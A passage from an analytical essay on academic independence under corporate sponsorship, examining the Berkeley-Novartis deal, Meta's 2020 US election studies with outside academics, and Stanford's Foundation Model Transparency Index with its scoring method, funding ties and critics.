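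Busch told Blumenstyk that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true. The department's research funding rose during the agreement, but so did funding at both comparison departments. Rausser credits the partnership with several discoveries, including a disease-resistance gene that researchers isolated from peppers and put into tomatoes.

The reviewers found no serious wrongdoing in the research. Rudy and Ten Eyck, who were on the team, conclude that the agreement had "very little impact" on the department. An internal university study had reached a similar conclusion in 2003. Robert Price, the university's vice chancellor for research, said that neither Novartis nor its successor had influenced the research, but the university newspaper cautioned in its report on the study that smaller institutions might be less able to resist pressure.

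Robert Spear, a public health professor who had helped lead the academic senate when the deal began, was disappointed that the reviewers did not examine more directly whether the money had skewed professors' priorities. His complaint matters because Novartis had chosen to fund Plant and Microbial Biology. Berkeley's reorganisation of its biologists in the 1980s and 1990s had concentrated molecular biology in that department and put researchers who studied how to control pests without chemicals in another. If Novartis wanted molecular biology, it had little need to change what the department's professors studied. The lack of a visible shift in their research is therefore only weak evidence that they would have been free to pursue questions Novartis disliked.

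The academic senate had raised one such question at the start when it asked whether the partnership would support research into the consequences of widespread use of new agricultural products, as well as research to develop them. La Porte's example was a tomato harvester from the university's Davis campus, which was economical only on large plots and helped a few big growers replace many small ones.

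According to Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights*, Novartis could review the work of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers before publication, and the university had not consulted the students about this. Many of the students were still angry or confused about it three years later, but many also said that the company had not interfered with their papers or delayed them.

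Berkeley sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions, 10 of which came at least partly from research that Novartis had supported. The company expressed interest in six and licensed none. The reviewers still objected that the terms gave the company first rights even to inventions that federal money had paid for. University officials replied that the company could take no more than a third of the inventions, in line with principles from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The reviewers thought this fell short of the spirit of those principles, since the company could look at all the inventions and take the best.

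The agreement did more damage to the department's reputation. A survey in the college around the time of the signing found that about two thirds of respondents were hostile to the department, and in 2004 the reviewers still considered relations among the college's professors a serious problem. Spear believed the deal had compromised the department as an honest source of information on important issues. Busch thought it gave the impression that the department was biased towards its funder. The four tests of critical independence do not measure this damage. Outsiders may have no reason to believe a group that reports its sponsor's product is safe, even if the group is free to publish anything it likes.

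The reviewers advised universities against similar deals. Even two of the agreement's critics at Berkeley, Gutierrez and Altieri, welcomed the reviewers' assurance that its direct effects on the university had been minimal, in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report* (2004). When the oil company BP later offered to fund a biofuels institute at Berkeley, the academic senate voted down an amendment to consider the review's recommendations, Consumer Watchdog reported.

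The department had a low score, but little visible harm followed. This is weak evidence against the balance argument because the department never faced the most important test, a finding that Novartis wanted to stop. No account describes such a finding, and Rudy and Ten Eyck report that research under the agreement led to no controversial technologies or products.

The later years of the agreement were also an easier test than the academic senate had expected. Its committee on academic freedom had worried more about the fourth and fifth years and a second contract than about the first two or three years. The agreement ran for its full five years, but there was no second contract. Novartis had merged its farm business with another company's to form Syngenta, which took over the agreement, and in 2002 it became clear that Syngenta would not renew it. Researchers have less reason to please a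 sponsor they know is leaving, and Spear recalled that professors worried less about skewed priorities from then on. Blumenstyk writes that Syngenta never gave a reason and that people blamed hostility to genetically modified crops outside the United States. But Dalton (2003), in *Nature*, quotes a Syngenta manager who said the company was concentrating on turning existing discoveries into products.

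Berkeley would have liked to continue the agreement. In 2004 Gray called the department "substantially healthier" than when it began, which suggests that the department could survive losing about a quarter of its research money. But he had overseen the agreement and was writing only months after it ended.

### The tenure of Ignacio Chapela

Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor of microbial ecology in another department of the same college, was one of the agreement's leading critics. In 2001 he and David Quist reported in *Nature* that they had found DNA from genetically modified crops in native maize in Mexico. Other scientists disputed the result. The result was also awkward for any company that had sold genetically modified corn, as Novartis had.

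Chapela then came up for tenure. A faculty committee and a panel of specialists recommended him, according to *Berkeley reverses tenure denial of outspoken university critic*, a report from the Canadian Association of University Teachers. His department and dean also supported him, according to *Female faculty hiring practices, tenure issues, decline in foreign student numbers*, a UC Davis news digest. A committee of the academic senate overruled these recommendations, and Chancellor Robert Berdahl denied him tenure in late 2003.

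Chapela said he was denied tenure because he had criticized the Novartis deal. More than 200 academics and others called for an investigation. In *Heavy Boots at Berkeley*, an essay sympathetic to Chapela, Rowe (2005) says the committee that opposed him included a professor involved in the deal. Chapela sued the university in April 2005. According to a newspaper report in GMWatch's *Chapela sues "the people who have bastardized" the university* (2005), he also claimed discrimination because of his Mexican origin.

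The university said little in its defence. Gray declined to discuss an "ongoing academic personnel case". That is a normal reason for silence, but it left outsiders unable to judge what part the disputed maize paper had played. Busch's team took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure, but concluded that the agreement had created a potential conflict of interest among administrators and that there was "little doubt" it had been a factor in the decision. They could not determine how much it had mattered.

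In May 2005 a new chancellor, Robert Birgeneau, gave Chapela tenure with back pay to 2003. He followed the advice of a six-member faculty committee that had reviewed the case on appeal, according to a news report in Siegel & Yee's *Critic of campus' ties with biotech lost initial bid*. The reversal shows that a second group of professors thought Chapela should stay, but it does not prove that the first decision was a punishment.

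None of these accounts says that Novartis or Syngenta asked anyone to oppose Chapela. If the reviewers are right, the pressure came from people inside the university who had a stake in the partnership. The five conditions mostly concern what a company could do to a research group, so they can fail to cover a university that protects the partnership on its own initiative. The condition that joint work be kept outside the core comes closest to covering this. Rausser had arranged for the whole college to receive an unusually large share of the overhead, which gave people outside the department an interest in the deal. If the joint work had been done in a separate body with its own contract, fewer of them might have had a reason to mind Chapela's criticism. But Chapela's dean supported him, so it is hard to argue that the college was simply defending its income.

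Faculty self-government also both threatened and protected Chapela's job, since one committee of professors opposed him and another restored him. Between those decisions, he spent well over a year not knowing whether he would keep his job. A younger colleague who saw this could reasonably have decided to keep quiet, even though Chapela won in the end.

### A damaging finding under another contract

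Under a separate arrangement, Syngenta sponsored research by another Berkeley researcher, Tyrone Hayes, who found that a common herbicide caused deformities in frogs. Syngenta disliked the finding. It tried to delay publication and put the work through a long internal review, according to a talk by the journalist Jennifer Washburn, a critic of commercial influence on universities, summarised in Open Society Foundations' *University Inc*. Hayes had to find new funding and repeat the research before he could publish.

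The same company could leave one group of Berkeley scientists alone and obstruct another. The most obvious difference is that Hayes had found something wrong with a product. Hayes could continue without the sponsor because he needed only money from it, which other funders could provide, and anyone can buy frogs and a common herbicide. A plant scientist whose finding came from Novartis's confidential database would have had to ask Novartis for the data again.

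## Meta and outside academics in the 2020 US election studies

Unlike Hayes, researchers who study Facebook cannot get what they need elsewhere. The company owns the system that ranks posts, keeps the records of who saw them, and can change the system at any time. In 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the next year, let 17 outside academics run experiments on its platforms during the US presidential election and promised in advance not to block their findings. The project is a good test of how well a right to publish protects researchers' independence when the company controls what they study.

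### How the project worked

Researchers at Facebook started the project by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, a 2018 initiative meant to give academics access to Facebook's data. Stroud and Tucker chose the other 15 academics, and Facebook (2020) stressed in its announcement that it had not selected them. The company also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

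Wagner described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics all had existing connections to Social Science One, so Meta had arguably already vetted them, though some were longtime critics of social media companies. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took none of its money. Academics who work with such a company often become its temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. These academics wanted no financial tie to Meta, so they never held the records of individual users. Meta's researchers worked with those records, while the academics checked the code and could watch on a shared screen as it ran.

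Meta and the academics designed the studies together. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The team then preregistered the studies by recording its hypotheses and planned analyses before it had the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the ones the researchers like. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants, while Meta altered their feeds and recorded what they did on the platforms.

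Academics led every paper and made the final decisions about the analysis and the text. Meta could read a paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but could not approve or reject it. Under the original rules, its executives would learn the results only a few weeks before publication. The team also agreed to deposit data without names in a University of Michigan archive so other researchers could rerun the analyses.

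### The scores and the prediction

| Condition | What the terms show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Meta did not employ the academics or control their conclusions, but it could refuse a design on three grounds | Partly met |
| Mixed support | The academics had university salaries, but Meta paid for the study and was the only source of the data and the platform | Not met |
| Active third party | An outside observer could report on the project, but could not supply evidence or enforce the terms | Partly met |
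| Joint work outside the core | The project had its own contract, and the published terms did not restrict the academics' other research | Met |
| Mutual need | Meta wanted research that outsiders would believe, but needed the academics for this only until the papers were out | Partly met |

The mixed support condition covers access as well as money, and the academics could not have done this work without Meta. A more lenient scorer might still count the condition as partly met, since none of them depended on Meta for a living.

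These scores are a little better than the Berkeley department's. They suggest that the academics would be freest when publishing, because Meta's only formal power over their decisions concerned the study designs. That prediction adds almost nothing, since the contract had already ruled out a veto. The prediction about evidence is more informative, because no outside body could find out whether Meta had told the academics everything relevant about its systems. The academics would also have trouble continuing this line of work if Meta lost interest.

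### Replacing the ranked feed

One experiment tested a popular proposal for making social media less divisive, which is to show users the newest posts first. Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to order posts. Andrew Guess of Princeton and Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford led a team that replaced this ranking with a chronological feed.

The team recruited US adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. The team randomly assigned some of them to the chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the others with the usual ranking. It invited participants to complete five surveys and tracked their activity on the platforms.

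The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, and also to reduce political knowledge and participation, as Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains. It certainly changed how people used the platforms. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, whereas those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. The second group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the first, and some of its members spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. The content of the feeds changed as well:

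| Type of content | Facebook: average share of feed, and change | Instagram: average share of feed, and change |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5%, up by 15.2% | 5.3%, up by 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6%, up by 68.8% | 1.3%, up by 22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2%, down by 43% | 1.6%, no decrease |

The changes are relative, so untrustworthy sources went from 2.6% of the Facebook feed to about 4.4%.

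The two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were on issues, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about politics, or whether they voted. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, and that people also get political information elsewhere. Many participants' friends also still had the ranked feed, so the algorithm could have influenced what those friends shared.

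The project published three other papers in July 2023. One found that removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the political news people saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but had no significant effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for some of their 23,377 participants, and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. The third paper, which was not an experiment, mapped the audiences for political news. It found that conservatives and liberals often saw different stories, and that 97% of the widely shared political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers.

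### Who interpreted the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the four papers added to a body of research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes.

Wagner thought some of these claims went beyond what the papers showed. He said no serious scholar had argued that social media alone caused polarisation, so ruling that out was not much of a finding. *Science*, which published three of the papers, also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. The academics hired their own publicists and refused to meet Meta's.

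The academics were therefore really free to publish. They openly disagreed with the company about their findings, and the paper on news audiences contained some that were awkward for it. According to Iyer's summary of that paper, political audiences were more separate in the posts they saw than in the posts they could have seen, and Facebook's algorithm was partly responsible. But this was a mild test of Meta's promise, because none of the first four papers contained a finding damaging enough to give the company a strong reason to regret it.

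Meta also influenced which results the public heard first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platform, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. Wagner also saw good reasons to start there, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals favour clear evidence of cause and effect. The academics agreed, though they could have begun with a paper broadly describing what circulated on Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for a tenure case. Many headlines about the first papers suggested that Facebook was not the problem.

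### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published an assessment, "Independence by permission", in *Science* alongside the first papers. He had observed 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours on the project, and conducted 41 interviews with its members. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But he thought the academics were independent only because Meta allowed them to be, and that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities.

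One of his reasons was that Meta limited the questions the academics could study. Early in the project, some of them wanted to invent new features for Facebook and test whether these reduced polarisation or helped people recognise true claims, but Meta did not agree. The academics could switch off the ranking or ask people to leave the platform for a while, but they could not design something that Meta might then face pressure to build. Meta may have had practical reasons to refuse, as the election was only a few months away. Even so, the refusal made the project less likely to find a change that would help, though it could still show that a particular change did not.

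Wagner's other main reason was that the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He could not establish whether this happened, though one episode was consistent with it. The lead researchers on one of the *Science* papers wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta would not provide it. After the journal accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic said that Meta had refused, the researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data.

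This may have been a misunderstanding. Wagner saw possible signs of Meta's researchers holding back only when the academics asked for data. On questions of method, Meta's researchers were keen to make suggestions, and the academics made the final choice.

Guess judged the same project more favourably, calling it a successful model for producing credible evidence while protecting users' privacy. He was defending the quality of the studies, which Wagner did not dispute, but the two disagree about whether other researchers should accept the same terms.

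The academics also depended on Meta for some of their measures. Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's classifier to decide who was liberal or conservative, and relied on the company's labels for sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, point out that a platform can choose how to define a concept and share only the data that fit its definition. Preregistration does not prevent this, since researchers can follow their plan exactly while using a measure they would not have chosen.

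### The emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues identified a problem with the chronological feed experiment. While the experiment was running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group was supposed to show what the normal algorithm did, but its members had an emergency version for much of the experiment.

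Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset that Meta had released to researchers, which recorded how often people viewed links to news articles. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by an independent rating of factual accuracy. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during the period when the emergency changes could have had an effect.

The 68.8% increase in the original experiment means that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of this gap. As a rough estimate, if the changes reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the normal ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%, compared with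 4.4% in the chronological feed. The normal ranking would still have reduced such content, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

This calculation probably overstates the correction in one respect, because the changes began more than a month into the experiment. But a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect, which would make the calculated correction too small. The two teams' measures also differed, since Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets, while the original team counted all posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly flagged.

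How the changes affected the findings on political attitudes is less clear. Those findings come from comparing the chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked feed, so they may not apply to Facebook in an ordinary month. This does not show that the normal feed would have made people more polarised, which Bagchi and colleagues did not test.

The original authors replied that their conclusions still stood. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms from outside the study period, and said their paper had already warned that a different ranking system might give different results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Both statements can be true, because readers could not have learned from a general warning that the ranking changed halfway through.

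Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The journal published the critique with an editorial, but its editor did not think the paper needed a correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science editors raise new doubts on Meta's claims it isn't polarizing*.

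Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the spread of false voter fraud claims gave it another obvious reason to make them. Bagchi and colleagues are more worried that a company could use this kind of arrangement to make itself look good. The academics had to register their plans in advance, so Meta knew what they would measure, but Meta did not have to register its plans for the algorithm. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

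### Being free to publish and knowing what to ask

The project's contract dealt thoroughly with the danger that Meta would suppress a result, but did much less about the danger that the academics would never learn of something that mattered to their results. A right to publish their findings does not help researchers request a dataset they have never heard of or correct for a change they do not know is relevant.

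The network data are the clearer example of the second problem. The academics made a request, were refused, and learned too late that a different one might have succeeded. The emergency changes are a less clear example, because Facebook had announced them and the academics could have asked about them. But the announcement was of limited use to anyone who did not know how the changes affected the data. Meta's engineers knew which parts of the ranking had changed and when. The academics would have had to recognise from an announcement about election safety that the changes also affected their control group.

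This problem falls under getting the evidence, one of the four tests, and it appeared roughly where the scores suggested it would. Wagner could attend the meetings and read the emails, but he could not find out what Meta's staff knew and had not mentioned. An outside body with the power to demand a record of changes to the algorithm might have caught the problem in 2020. Instead, a team with no part in the project found it nearly four years later. Meta neither funded nor reviewed that team's work, but the team too depended on Meta's data, and Facebook has not updated the dataset the team used since 2022.

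The academics faced a difficult choice between exploring the raw data themselves and staying off Meta's payroll. They stayed off the payroll, though they would perhaps have noticed more for themselves as temporary employees with access to the data. A rule that measures independence only by money would favor their choice, but it would not account for the access they gave up.

### Later papers, and experiments without permission

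Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, and they appeared two years after that. Wagner thought the delay had made the findings less likely to lead to major changes on the platforms before the 2024 election. He did not blame Meta, and the project's size may be enough to explain the delay. But a company under criticism can benefit from slow research even if it does nothing to slow it down.

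The team was still publishing findings from its 2020 data in 2026. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their political knowledge or polarisation. In July, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) that the average user saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, but that exposure was highly concentrated. Removing posts from these sources did not measurably change people's attitudes.

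Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, examined the July paper in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For the median Facebook user, 1.1% of content came from untrustworthy sources. But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The academics published this figure even though it was unflattering to Meta.

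Rizoiu considers the paper good science but doubts that its "untrustworthy" label covered enough sources. A source got the label only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, so any source they missed counted as trustworthy. This gap can be large. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody flagged had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged. The academics could report whatever they found with Meta's measure, but they had no comparable measure of their own.

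The experiment also could not be repeated in the United States today, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. The academics have been able to finish their papers, but they depend on Meta's decisions to continue the research with new data. This fits the low score for mixed support, though Meta does not seem to have ended the programme because of anything the academics published.

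Other researchers have since shown that some experiments do not need the company's consent. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a team in the United States used a browser extension to alter what 1,256 volunteers saw on X for ten days. Increasing or reducing the amount of content with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility changed how polarised the volunteers were, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. A second team, which also worked without direct involvement from a platform, found that X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The team suspected that switching an algorithm off had no effect in earlier studies because users' first exposure to it had already had a lasting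 effect.

The new experiments do not show that Meta's involvement produced the earlier null results. They used another platform in other years, and the browser extension targeted hostile political content specifically, whereas the chronological feed changed everything at once. They do show that researchers can sometimes run a test that a company refuses to allow. But a browser extension does not reveal what the company has changed behind the feed, so a team using one could still miss an emergency change during its experiment.

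## Stanford's scoring of AI developers on transparency

Researchers also don't need a company's permission to study what it has already told the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this, scoring companies that make foundation models out of 100 for how much they disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which their developers and others build products. A Stanford team, with colleagues at other universities, published the index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

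The team corresponds with the developers it scores, and some of those developers help fund the Stanford institute that houses it. The team has still given low marks to most of the developers it scores. Of the cases so far, this one looks most like a team staying independent while in close contact with developers.

### How a company gets its score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and whether the company discloses its policy on suing outsiders who test it in good faith.

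On one upstream indicator, a developer gets a point for disclosing whose computers it used to build the model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024. In 2025 it named no provider and got no point, although nine of the 13 companies scored that year disclosed theirs. The team counts only information the company itself discloses, so a newspaper report about OpenAI's data centres could not have earned the point.

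Two team members score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and online meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The team also showed companies the public materials a few days before release, as a courtesy.

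A rise of nearly 10 points is large compared with the draft average of about 31. Much of it may be justified, because scorers can overlook or misread a document. But companies have no reason to contest points they were wrongly given, so the procedure would tend to raise scores even if the scorers made equally many mistakes in both directions.

### How the method changed

In 2023 the team searched for public information about ten companies and scored them on 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition it kept the indicators but asked companies to write reports on themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* states that the team contacted 19 companies and 14 provided reports. Companies could include information they had never disclosed before, and on average each did so for 16.6 indicators.

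The 2025 edition kept nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training. Others became easier. Several ask about the five largest sources of data instead of every source, and a company can get a point for saying that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

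Fewer companies cooperated this time. Of the 23 the team contacted, seven wrote reports. The team prepared reports on six more, using an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude to search company websites. Anthropic was one of those six companies, but people checked the agent's findings and assigned all the scores.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
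| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the published average.

### Whether disclosure really fell in 2025

Stanford University (2025) announced that the average had fallen from 58 to 40, and noted that the criteria had changed. The companies had changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, whereas the five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63. The published scores make it possible to remove this effect:

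| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −2 |

About two thirds of the reported fall therefore came from scoring different companies. Most of the rest came from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Declining to write a report may be a form of secrecy, so the last row probably understates the decline. That row also doesn't show how much individual scores changed, with IBM rising by 31 points and Meta falling by 29.

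These averages do not show whether scores fell because companies disclosed less or because the questions became stricter. Finding out would require comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, and Wan and colleagues give examples of such changes but no totals. They do show that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Mistral's score fell partly because its main model in 2024 was free to download and its main model in 2025 was not. Disclosure fell at several important companies, but the evidence does not show that it fell by 17 points across the industry.

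Comparing the averages for 2023 and 2025 means very little. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the indicators did not change, although some of it came from asking companies for reports. Comparisons within the 2025 edition also need care, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. The gap was smaller on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model is free to download, where companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Some of the difference between IBM's and xAI's scores therefore reflects which companies answered the team's questions.

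### Who pays for the index

Wan and colleagues name no funder. The index belongs to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Both have relationships with many of the companies in the index, including partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and deny that they affected the scores.

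Companies can buy membership of Stanford HAI for $5 million a year for three years, according to its brochure *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), which carries praise from executives at Google and IBM. A member can direct $1.155 million a year, or 23% of its fee, to research and other activities at Stanford that match its own AI priorities. It can also send visiting researchers and make itself known to students it might hire. In 2021–22, before the index existed, the programme distributed almost $1.5 million across the university, and some of the projects concerned foundation models, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023).

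HAI's income was $36.2 million in 2024–25, of which $30.3 million was "gifts and other income", according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The accounts do not separate companies from foundations and individual donors. One founding membership would equal about 14% of total income, so HAI could probably survive losing a single sponsor, though the loss would certainly be noticeable.

Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), a statement by its co-director John Etchemendy, says the institute seeks money from five kinds of source so that it does not depend on any one. It also promises that "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." Other Stanford rules also limit funders' influence. Stanford University's template for gift letters gives the university ownership of any data that a gift pays for. Under Stanford AI Lab's *AI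 Lab Affiliates Program*, a company that gives extra money can ask for it to go to a particular topic or professor, but the programme's director decides.

These rules protect publication better than they protect the choice of research questions. A founding member cannot stop a paper under HAI's policy, but it can help decide which projects get part of its fee. The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* reports that some other Stanford programmes offer their highest-paying members seats on governance boards.

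People also move between the institute and the developers. HAI's deputy director left for Anthropic in 2022. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 index, joined Google that October. According to the paper, the team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, so there is no sign of favouritism.

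### The scores and the prediction

| Condition | What the terms show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Developers do not employ the team or decide the scores, and HAI's policy gives sponsors no control over results | Met |
| Mixed support | The team could work from public documents, but nobody has published the index's budget | Partly met |
| Active third party | When the index began, no outside body could make developers disclose what it asked about | Not met |
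| Joint work outside the core | The index is not a joint project with any developer, but the centre that runs it has company partners | Partly met |
| Mutual need | Sponsors want Stanford's research and students, but a developer can ignore the index | Partly met |

The third condition would now count as partly met. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The team matched its data indicators to the official template.

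On the original terms, Stanford's scoring meets one condition, partly meets three and does not meet one, the same tally as Meta's election project. Since the conditions count equally, the balance argument predicts about the same amount of independence overall, but in a different form. The Stanford team should find it easy to choose its questions and publish unwelcome answers, because it meets the condition of a separate core, and should have the most trouble getting evidence.

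The record fits this well. The team chose a subject that developers were unlikely to pick, and in 2025 it added questions about government contracts and whistleblower protection. It reported that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies earned no points for basic information about their models. Stanford HAI's leaders were just as blunt in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), where they criticised Google DeepMind for holding back papers for six months and called OpenAI "ClosedAI".

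The institute also kept Google as a partner after publishing the company's scores in the index, a test that the Berkeley department and the Meta project never properly faced. Google received 40 points in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and was still a partner in December 2025. However, a middling transparency score probably does Google very little harm. It does not stop a product from going on sale, and nearly all of Google's main competitors scored about the same or worse. A sponsor that accepts such scores might still object to evidence that its model is dangerous.

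IBM, a corporate partner, got the highest score in the history of the index, which looks more awkward. Sponsorship is unlikely to explain the score, because IBM was already working with HAI when it scored 64, and anyone can read the disclosures that earned it 95. They include the cost of building one of its models, about $10 million, and only one other company disclosed such a figure. IBM sells to businesses, which may want this information before they buy. It also followed the format of the team's sample answers almost throughout, so some of its high score may come from knowing how to present its answers.

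### Critics of the index

Soon after the first edition, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues objected that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Their critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They had a stake in the matter because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model, or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought the index had scored it far too low.

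Their main example was GPT-4, which got 48 points although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. They thought researchers would have given it zero. By their count, access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its training data was worth only three points out of 100. They also argued that a rich company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents of little value. They found factual errors too. For example, BLOOM-Z lost a point for not disclosing who owned the computers behind it, although that information is in its published paper.

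The index team replied that releasing the weights helps a developer on six indicators. Lambert and colleagues found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points without releasing its weights. The team also said it would give points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might accuse them of.

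The 2025 edition meets some of these objections. The team now counts a test as reproducible by outsiders only if the company publishes its code and prompts. The critics had complained that nobody could see how much companies' responses changed the scores, and the team now reports the average change. OpenAI got no points for information about its model or its computing. Nathan Lambert, who led the critique, was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators. But IBM's use of the sample answers suggests the worry about form-filling was reasonable.

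In introducing the critique, Lambert also charged that the index defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies. If so, the team could be free to criticise every developer while using a standard that the industry finds comfortable. The 2025 changes give this some support, because the team narrowed its questions about data sources partly after talking to companies, though it may simply have learned which questions were impossible to answer. And the results were not comfortable for the largest American developers, all of which scored below 50 except IBM.

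### Needing little from the developers

The index may be independent because developers have little they could withdraw from it. The three editions allow a rough test of this, because the team relied on developers more in some editions than in others.

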